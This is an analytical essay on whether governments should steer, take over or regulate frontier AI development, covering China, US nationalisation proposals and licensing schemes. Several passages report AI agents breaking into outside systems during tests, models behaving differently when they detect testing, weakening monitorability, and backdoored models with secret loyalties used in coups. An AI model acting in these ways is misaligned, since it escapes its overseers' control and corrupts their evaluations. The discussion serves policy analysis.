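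Officials can also gain influence through a very small stake. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint one of three directors. ByteDance owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot. A fund linked to the CAC took a similar 1% stake in an Alibaba subsidiary. Unlike the non-voting American shares described earlier, such stakes give the state a say in the company's decisions, though they earn it almost nothing. Both subsidiaries had media businesses, so the purchases probably had more to do with censorship than with frontier AI.

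State direction has hurt developers most clearly by pushing them towards domestic chips. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Two months later, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use domestic chips. DeepSeek had already tried, with official encouragement, to train a model on chips from China's Huawei. According to the Financial Times, the attempt failed repeatedly, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and delayed the model. That report relied on unnamed sources, but it fits Wang's view that Beijing is making the chip shortage worse.

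Beijing may be accepting a delay now to become independent later. Guaranteed customers give Huawei money and experience to improve its chips, which would matter a great deal if the United States cut off all chip sales. The burden falls on today's frontier developers, while any benefit will come years from now.

Officials also try to keep people and technology at home. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States. Such advice protects trade secrets but cuts researchers off from foreign colleagues.

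On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Their announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments for a month but required exporters to register immediately. Registration is required when a company sells or licenses a listed technology abroad, or when the technology's owner comes under foreign control. The second condition could cover deals such as Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, which the commerce ministry began examining in January 2026.

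The proposed export bans cover AI that generates malicious code and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the core technology of models trained on the country's most sensitive data. AI that helps find software weaknesses would need a licence. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that developers releasing open-source technology would get licences almost automatically. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models over the internet, because the commerce ministry does not count that as exporting the technology. The draft is looser here than the American order of June 2026, which treated online use of Anthropic's models as an export.

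DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration within a week, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. The controls have not stopped China's open-weight releases, but they give officials a way to stop them. Officials could make an automatic licence discretionary, which could affect companies around the world that now build products on these models.

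### General AI or wide use

Some observers think the Chinese state is racing to build general AI, meaning a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Others think the state cares more about getting existing AI into factories, hospitals and government offices.

An article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, contains evidence for both. It appeared in a CAC magazine on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay. In Cowhig's translation (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026), Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". He wants China to mobilise resources across the whole country and rely on its own technology. But he also asks for "an application-oriented approach", with innovation as the driving force and security as a baseline.

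Chen describes mainly political dangers. In China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he warns that hostile forces can use AI to spread rumours cheaply and so threaten "China's political, institutional and ideological security". He also mentions automated hacking, foreign spies who use AI to collect data, and Chinese users who give sensitive information to foreign chatbots. He recommends a platform to monitor AI risks, laws on AI research and use, and more work on chips and basic technology. He therefore wants both more supervision and faster technical progress, which is quite different from Amodei's proposal.

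Hengesbaugh argues in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* that a one-party state has its own reasons to restrain AI. A Chinese developer whose agents escaped and broke into a government system could expect severe punishment. Fear of punishment is a plausible reason for caution, but it works best against accidents that officials can see. It may also lead a company to conceal an accident, which would prevent other developers from learning from it.

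The case that China is racing begins with the state's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's second-highest decision-making body, called for attention to what translators render as either "general AI" or "general-purpose AI". Companies are more explicit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is general AI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has talked about building superintelligence.

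The Chinese state has published detailed plans for the wide use of AI. Its "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 covers science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports a goal of 70% adoption of AI agents and similar systems across major industries by 2027. No published plan sets a comparable target for general AI.

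The second reading fits the state's published priorities better, because officials have to meet adoption targets, while talk of rivalry requires little of them. But a secret military project would not appear in a public plan, and China may be emphasising applications because it lacks the chips to compete in frontier training. Its priorities could change if the shortage eased.

The race argument depends on the companies' aims as well as the state's. Even if Beijing cares mostly about adoption, DeepSeek and Alibaba would probably keep trying to reach the frontier during an American slowdown. To slow them down, the Chinese government would have to restrain them. Its current rules give it power over releases, but it has little experience of limiting training.

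### China's bid to lead on international rules

China's international proposals on AI include a Global AI Governance Initiative (2023), a plan to help developing countries build AI capacity (2024) and a governance action plan (2025). Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

China pressed its case again around the July 2026 conference. Ruwitch (2026), in *Who should regulate global AI?*, described China as making "a big play to be the global leader" in regulating AI. In a speech that month, President Xi Jinping objected to countries stretching the idea of national security, a complaint China often makes about American chip controls. By September, TC260's framework gave the new organisation a leading role in international cooperation on safety. In October, the commerce ministry promised easier technology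 exports for joint projects among the organisation's members.

There is some evidence that China has a real interest in shared safety. The ministry justified its ban on exporting AI for malicious code partly on the grounds that everyone would be in danger if terrorists or criminals obtained it. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body, proposed a framework under the United Nations with cross-border tests, early warnings and emergency responses. An AI system that nobody controls would threaten the Communist Party as much as anyone else, so China also has selfish reasons to want such measures, which makes its concern more credible.

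Wong and Fedasiuk see China's proposals as a campaign for influence. They argue that if other countries adopt Chinese standards, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell their models there, and American companies will face higher costs and political dilemmas. They think China would gain diplomatically even if its proposals were mostly for show, and they want the United States to take part in the negotiations. The offer of easier exports to members supports their reading, because it rewards countries for joining a Chinese-led body. TC260's framework also supports it, because it lists "unilateral" export controls by certain countries among the security risks of AI, next to faulty components and stolen model weights.

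Chinese officials have the same suspicion of the United States. *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* (Sizov, 2026) reports Chen's warning that countries ahead in AI may "monopolise" industry standards and build closed systems.

The two motives can coexist, as they did among Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers. A shared early-warning system could prevent a disaster and also raise the standing of whoever proposed it, so other governments would do better to judge each proposal by its terms. Promises that required China to give something up would be the best evidence of its intentions. For example, it could let foreign evaluators test DeepSeek's strongest unreleased model, report its own developers' accidents promptly or accept a limit on training that outsiders could verify. The export preferences and capacity-building plans don't require China to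 do any of these things.

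## Whether the state should take over frontier development

In a state takeover, officials would direct frontier AI research themselves, either by owning the developers or by merging them into one project under government contract. When a government only buys a model or delays its release, the company stays in charge of the research. No government has announced a frontier project of this kind, but in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build general AI, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

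### The forecast of 2024

The best-known prediction of a takeover is *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The arrangement would probably resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, so the state would not have to own the companies. Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in rapid progress because he founded an investment firm focused on general AI, according to his Stanford Digital Economy Lab profile (2024).

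Aschenbrenner thought that a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems by itself, would help convince Washington to mobilise. By December 2026 something like this had happened. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had held back Mythos because of its hacking skills. But the government had not mobilised. Trump dismissed the warnings, his June order rejected licensing, and the companies are still competitors. The Cairo Review judged in June that the United States was "not close to formal nationalization". Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, however, and he always expected the government to act late.

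He also called the project inevitable, which is harder to defend. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, argues that rising costs favour fewer developers but not necessarily a single one. If training a model costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies can split the market and both make a profit. Governments can also get what they need through contracts, as they do with weapons makers.

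### The case for takeover

A private company probably can't protect its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service. Aschenbrenner thinks this alone justifies a government project, because no startup could vet and monitor its staff or physically protect its data centres well enough. If a rival steals the weights, American precautions may do little good, because the rival can run the model without them.

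A government could, however, protect several companies or require them to protect themselves. Suppose three developers each face an independent 10% risk of having their model weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 27% (1 − 0.9³), so a single project would be safer if its own risk were below 27%. It would have fewer systems to defend, but foreign spies would concentrate on it. The government's own security record is not reassuring either. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency.

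Merging the American developers would remove the domestic competition that gives each company a reason to rush. It might also lengthen the lead over China, because three companies that now train similar models separately could pool their chips to train one model with three times as many. A longer lead would give officials more time for caution, but they might not use it. Forethought's analysis points out that a government that had set up a project to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

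Aschenbrenner doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if the situation changed every week. That is a good argument for letting an official act quickly, but the government can do so without owning the developers. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide within hours.

**Democratic command.** Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be at least as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, which nobody would let the head of a startup command. He trusts courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders more than the special boards that AI companies have designed for themselves. Those boards have a poor record. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days. But his argument depends on a government in control of superintelligence remaining subject to the courts and Congress.

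**Public benefit.** *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, proposes a takeover only if investors conclude that the two companies cannot make lasting profits. Public laboratories would then develop the models, and the data centres would run like water or electricity utilities. The laboratories would aim for useful AI instead of general AI, take no advertising and train only on properly licensed data.

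Waiting for a collapse would make the purchase much cheaper. The two companies would have cost about $2 trillion at the valuations people were discussing in June. But Schneier and Sanders expect a collapse because they think the leading models are nearly interchangeable and free ones are only a few months behind. If they are right, the government has less reason to buy the companies, because it could run the free models on public computers, as several countries already do. Readers of Schneier's blog also doubted that the present administration would run the laboratories for the public good.

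### The case against takeover

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes every version of nationalisation, including the 50% public stake that Senator Sanders wants. He and other critics base their case on four claims about what a takeover would do.

**A state takeover would lose talent and slow development.** Thierer argues that officials would have to choose between technical approaches that competition now tests, and he credits the growth of the internet to businesses that didn't need permission. But the US government paid for the network from which the internet grew, which weakens his example. Public money has often worked well for early research, but it is more doubtful that officials could run an industry that releases new products every few months.

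The more serious problem is staffing. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let unhappy researchers leave. Aschenbrenner would add extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to quit. Few researchers with an offer from another company would accept both civil-service pay and these restrictions, and many foreign researchers might not get a security clearance. China's restraint supports this objection. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing, which could seize its developers far more easily than Washington could, prefers to steer them partly because a nationalised laboratory might lose its best people and slow down. But the damage would depend on the terms. Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, belongs to the government, but a contractor employs its scientists, so civil-service pay scales don't apply to them.

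**It would create a single point of failure.** If the managers of the only project misread a warning, there would be no other team with comparable models to correct them. Rival companies have a commercial reason to find faults in each other's systems. The state could keep some of this scrutiny by running two laboratories. The United States did this for nuclear weapons in 1952, when it founded a laboratory at Livermore partly to compete with Los Alamos. But two competing laboratories would bring back some of the pressure to rush.

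**A state takeover would end competition.** A company that withholds its best model loses customers to one that sells a similar model, but a state monopoly could withhold its best models without losing customers to a rival. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell the state project's models, but concedes that this would be a weaker check than real competition, because a government can reverse a policy more easily than a company can ignore its rivals.

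Thierer worries that politicians could control models' answers, and points to the Trump administration's use of its special share in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. That case shows that officials will use such powers for purposes that have little to do with the original justification, though keeping a steel plant open is very different from censorship.

**A state takeover would drive rivals to mobilise.** Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power can safely let another build superintelligence first. China would be in danger, along with everyone else, if an American project lost control of its system, and at America's mercy if the project succeeded. China would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project beforehand, by corrupting a training run or, at the extreme, by bombing a data centre. The United States would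 have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage can deter rival states from seeking AI dominance. It calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, the paper recommends making data centres more transparent to rivals, building them far from cities and agreeing in advance how each side would escalate. Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, both had business interests in military AI.

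Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object in *Against racing to AGI* that such deterrence itself risks military escalation. It is also unclear what would trigger a response, since a rival can see a missile launch but may not know what a training run will produce. The threat may not be believable either. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it never attacked, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

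A private project close to superintelligence would also be at risk of sabotage. A state takeover would increase that risk only if it convinced Beijing that Washington was trying to dominate, and there are signs that it would. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that private safety commitments will not restrain Washington. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme intended to beat China could prompt it to start racing.

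### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a takeover. It began slowly. Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a first grant of $6,000. The full effort began only in December 1941, and the first bomb exploded less than four years later.

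Only the state could use an atomic bomb, so the government lost no sales by keeping the Manhattan Project secret. AI developers pay for part of their research by selling models to the public, and a secret state project would have to replace that income with taxes. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American output, which would be about $100 billion a year today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* compares this to the yearly commitment to Stargate, a single private data-centre programme. Since private companies are already committing money on that scale, the need for funding, which was a good reason for the state to build the bomb, is a poor reason for it to take over frontier AI.

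**The Manhattan Project had no industry to displace.** The government hired companies such as DuPont to build and run its factories, but none of them already had an atomic bomb business. In a takeover today, the government would have to compensate companies and disentangle their businesses, which the Manhattan Project avoided.

**The Manhattan Project's secrecy kept most of Congress uninformed but did not keep out Soviet spies.** Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the project, and Harry Truman learned of it properly only after becoming president in April 1945. By then Soviet intelligence had sources inside Los Alamos, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied an American design. Military guards and wartime censorship failed to stop the kind of theft that a state takeover of AI would have to prevent,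 though a private effort might have leaked more. The Soviet Union still needed uranium and years of factory building to use what it stole, whereas a thief with a model's weights needs only chips.

**The Manhattan Project outlived its original purpose.** Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. This supports Forethought's worry that a project built to win a race would be hard to pause.

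### Seizing power without human help

Aschenbrenner's argument for democratic command is weakest if AI makes it easier to overthrow a democracy. Coup leaders have always needed other people's cooperation. In August 1991, a coup attempt by Soviet hardliners collapsed after special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the soldiers, officials and engineers who might refuse.

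Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each of them independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.004%. If AI replaces all but ten of them, that chance rises to about 90%.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey even illegal orders. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves that person once the armed forces rely on it. A small group could also keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan and hack better than anyone who tried to resist.

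A national project would make it easier for a president to use AI to seize power. The president already commands the army, and if no rival developer had comparable models, few outsiders would have the skill to find a secret loyalty in the project's models. Company executives pose a similar danger, particularly as AI replaces the employees who might report them. They have no army, so they would need to take control of the state's weapons, perhaps through a model they had sold to the Pentagon. They also face courts, police and competitors they do not control. An executive would therefore face more obstacles than a president, but the danger from companies would grow quickly if one gained a long lead.

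The proposed safeguards apply to governments and companies alike:

- Developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, including models for military use.
- Outside experts inspect models and training records for secret loyalties.
- The armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person can direct enough of it to seize power.
- Legislators and other independent bodies get access to strong models too, so that the executive has no monopoly on them.

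Some of these would restrict what a government can do with its own weapons. Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, the two uses that Anthropic refused the Pentagon, would also help a would-be dictator. Hegseth reasonably objected to a supplier setting such limits, but Congress could put them into law. Even laws may not be enough. Forethought's researchers had seen no plan that came close to stopping a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. This is their main reason for concluding, tentatively, that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good.

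### Four arrangements compared

Two other proposals are meant to share control between countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its design on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that governments founded in 1964. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would leave development to companies but open their shares to investors and governments everywhere.

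| Arrangement | Safety | Speed | Concentration of power | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies under rules | Depends on enforcement; several sets of weights to guard | High, because of competition | Lowest, unless one company pulls far ahead | Already exists, with weak rules |
| National project | No domestic race, but perhaps a fiercer one with China | More chips per model, but more bureaucracy and staff losses | Highest | Low now, higher after a disaster |
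| Multinational project | Members could pause together | Pooled chips, slower decisions | High, but allies hold some vetoes | Very low now |
| Open global investment | Depends on the host government's rules | Close to today's | Varies with voting rights and the number of companies | Moderate, except for investors from rival countries |

Under the Intelsat plan, nine democracies would found the project and ban frontier training outside it. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to train into a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five allies. Each founder could also shut down the project's data centres remotely, in case the American government tried to seize them.

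These are much stronger limits on a president than a purely national project would have. Forethought's proposal tentatively calls an international project the best feasible option, while its 2024 analysis leaned against centralisation. The two can be reconciled if the vetoes work, but no state has ever given allies the power to shut off its most important strategic technology. Trump's rejection of any "globalist scheme" makes a treaty unlikely for now.

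Bostrom's argument relies on investors' self-interest. A foreign government that owned, for example, up to 20% of an American developer would have less reason to sabotage it, and wealthy shareholders everywhere would resist an attempt to nationalise it. The host government would continue to set safety rules. Bostrom also argues that a national project would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who are not American.

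Wide ownership doesn't guarantee wide control. Bostrom's illustration includes ordinary shares with one vote each and founders' shares with 1,000. If founders' shares made up 1% of the total, their holders would have 91% of the votes. In one version of his model, the government favours a single company and holds back its competitors, which would concentrate power almost as much as a national project. China's participation is the least realistic part. The US government tried in June 2026 to keep foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, so it is unlikely to let Beijing buy a fifth of the company.

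Private development under binding rules is the best choice on present evidence, mainly because it can be changed. A government that regulates companies can still take them over later, but a president who controls the only frontier project may never give it up. Stronger evidence that companies cannot protect their model weights, or that no rule can slow a domestic race, would change this judgment.

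If the government waits, officials might improvise a takeover during an emergency, when nobody has time to design safeguards. Congress could decide in advance what would justify a takeover, which legislators must be told, and when government control would end. Aschenbrenner himself suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leading officials, so that Congress is not shut out as it was in the 1940s.

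## The case for binding rules and how to protect them from capture

If companies keep control of frontier research, governments can either require them to be careful or trust them to be. Defenders of binding rules argue that a frontier model can harm people who never agreed to the risk, that a company loses ground to its rivals if it takes precautions alone, and that outsiders cannot check its safety claims. They conclude that someone with legal authority must set and enforce a minimum standard.

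Each premise rules out an alternative to government intervention. If a model could harm only its buyers, they could negotiate protection in their contracts. If caution had no commercial downside, companies could make voluntary safety commitments and keep them. If outsiders could check companies' claims, customers and insurers could favour those whose claims were true.

### The evidence from 2026

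Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's Claude models have reached outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

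Britain's AISI had a similar accident while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and in a few runs they took action against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI found that no harm had resulted. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then resumed most of its work after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. All these incidents are good evidence that harm can reach outsiders, but the models ran without the safeguards that protect released versions, so it's hard to infer the likely size of that harm. Because AISI is a government body, its accident also shows that putting officials in charge of testing doesn't remove the danger.

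Companies have also become more open about how caution hurts their competitive position. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and work on the models' behaviour. He called this a very substantial delay because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for its Gemini model's latest advance. OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

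Both companies want rules that would bind their rivals, so they have a reason to stress the disadvantage of slowing down alone. But each of them did slow down alone, which counts against the strongest version of the premise, that competition prevents any company from doing so. Amodei describes a "race to the top" as well as one to the bottom. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, they tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become more interested in the practice. Competition therefore limits how much care a company will take alone but doesn't eliminate it. Still, one careless developer could cause a disaster, which is why Amodei argues that nobody should rely on self-regulation as a complete solution.

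The best evidence that outsiders can't check safety claims comes from METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk of catastrophe from models pursuing aims of their own was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that readers of the public version could not see.

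For the second review, Anthropic gave METR much more non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed the risk had been low, but said the mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In the autumn, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for a dramatic speed-up.

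Even full access doesn't give an evaluator certainty. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports AISI's finding that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. For example, a model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of cases.

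The premise is therefore true, but it creates a problem for regulators. Demanding proof that a model is safe may force them to block every strong model, while accepting the best available evidence will let some dangerous models through.

### From aircraft to a speed limit

Amodei published his first detailed plan for binding rules in June 2026. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft, which are useful but can kill many people if somebody designs them badly. American airlines cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. His version for AI would work like this:

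1. A developer trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power.
2. A qualified outsider tests the model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.
3. The government considers the results. It can block the release, or reverse it, if the model poses an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.
4. The developer protects the model's weights against theft throughout, and promptly reports safety incidents.

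The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government licenses and inspects. Amodei wanted protections against political favouritism, but the essay doesn't specify them.

He had previously supported only disclosure laws. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Mythos's hacking ability convinced him that the dangers were now definite enough to regulate. He adds that the most powerful systems may later need stricter rules, closer to those for nuclear materials.

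An aircraft is a convenient thing to certify because it can't crash before it flies. An AI model can do harm before its release, as the break-ins during testing showed, so Amodei's November plan extends the rules to training and internal use. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five parts:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a new frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
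- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test every frontier model. Officials could stop training and internal use as well as releases, through a defined process that avoided "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to let evaluators work inside it, with the access that Anthropic has already promised.
- **A speed limit.** The law would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
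- **Pacing.** The law would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

The wait sets a company back by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. In 60 days with the old model, the company would do work that would take 50 days with the new one, so a 60-day wait would set it back 10 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would set it back 30 days. The rule therefore slows companies most when AI contributes most to its own improvement, which is when Amodei thinks they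 most need slowing.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into a detailed forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The longer delay is about a third of a year, while Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". The forecasts are speculative, but the explanation for the small effect is sound, which is that the previous AI model is usually only slightly worse than the new one.

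Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h when the only safe choice is to stop. If runaway self-improvement took six generations of models, a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days. This is a strong objection to relying on the wait alone, but Amodei's plan would also let officials block training altogether.

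### OpenAI's statement of the same day

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also appeared on 30 November. It proposes that frontier companies agree on limits to how capable AI can become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

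OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5, so a lower score is better. A single score is easy to compare, but it is a poor measure of particular dangers and could hide a gap like the one between Kimi K3's web design and hacking abilities.

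*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI had been more specific in September, when it asked for compulsory testing, independent assessment, incident reports and evaluation before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

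| | Amodei, June | Amodei, November | OpenAI, 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the duties begin | After training above a computing threshold | At the start of training or internal use | Before passing an agreed level of capability |
| Who checks | An agency or licensed evaluators | The same, plus evaluators inside each company | Not specified |
| What officials can stop | Releases | Releases, internal use and training | Not specified |
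| Limit on pace | None | A wait before a model improves its successors, and an industry-wide limit | Shared limits that loosen over time |

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton quotes, expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a binding federal law would need substantial Republican support.

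### Ignorance, bad timing and queues

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that officials lack the knowledge to make good decisions about a complicated economy, because that knowledge is scattered among the people who work in it. Musk makes a version of this argument when he doubts that officials could judge whether a model is fit for release. The argument is a good reason to keep officials from telling companies how to build a model, but it is weaker against a rule under which companies must produce evidence of safety for paid experts to examine. AISI, a government body, has found serious problems in frontier models, so a state can acquire this expertise. When experts remain unsure whether a model is safe, the developer is often unsure too.

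A rule written too early may also target the wrong danger. The Collingridge dilemma is that by the time people understand a new technology's effects, it has become hard to change. Amodei's original answer was to require disclosure first and use the information to write better rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticised this as too slow. California passed its disclosure law in September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If a mild law took that long, legislators were unlikely to pass a strict one before the arrival of the powerful AI that Amodei expected within one or two years. Amodei now accepts that disclosure isn't enough. Legislators can reduce the risk of targeting the wrong danger by putting the general duty into law and letting an agency revise the tests, though this gives the agency more power, which companies can try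 to influence.

Queues are a serious objection to approval because they grow suddenly. Suppose one team of testers can handle c models a year and a models arrive. If arrivals and the length of tests both vary at random, the average wait before a test begins, in years, is

wait = a / (c × (c − a))

A team that can test 12 models a year will keep each developer waiting one month if six arrive, three months if nine do and 11 months if 11 do. Approval therefore needs testers with time to spare, because a team that is busy 92% of the time could hold up the industry for most of a year, even though it may look efficient to a budget office.

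A deadline helps, but it can also lead officials to approve a product without enough scrutiny. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote the standard of proof for capture, and two colleagues found that medicines approved just before an official deadline later had more safety problems than other medicines. The US drug regulator disputed the analysis. Amodei's proposal would be safer if a missed deadline gave the developer a right to a quick hearing instead of automatic approval.

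Officials can also use approval to reward friends. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic shows that officials can treat one company differently even without an approval law. Such a law could make favouritism easier by giving officials a permanent veto, or harder by making them apply the same published test to every company.

### Approval compared with liability

Sacks would avoid these problems by relying on product liability. Developers would not have to wait for approval to release a model, and no official would decide which company may sell. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes can use everything it knows about its model to prevent that harm.

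The legal economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in 1984. He found that liability works better when companies know more about the danger than officials do. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims would be unlikely to sue successfully. Frontier AI has all three features, so there is a reasonable case for each.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion expects to earn $20 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the release is a net loss for society. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 billion and it still expects to profit. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers could cover a disaster of that size. By contrast, the developer could pay for a $10 billion accident in full, so liability would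 give it a good reason to be careful.

Victims would also have to prove where the harm came from. That was possible at Hugging Face, but it would be much harder if criminals ran an altered copy of an open-weight model. A successful lawsuit can take years, and compensation comes too late for people killed in a disaster.

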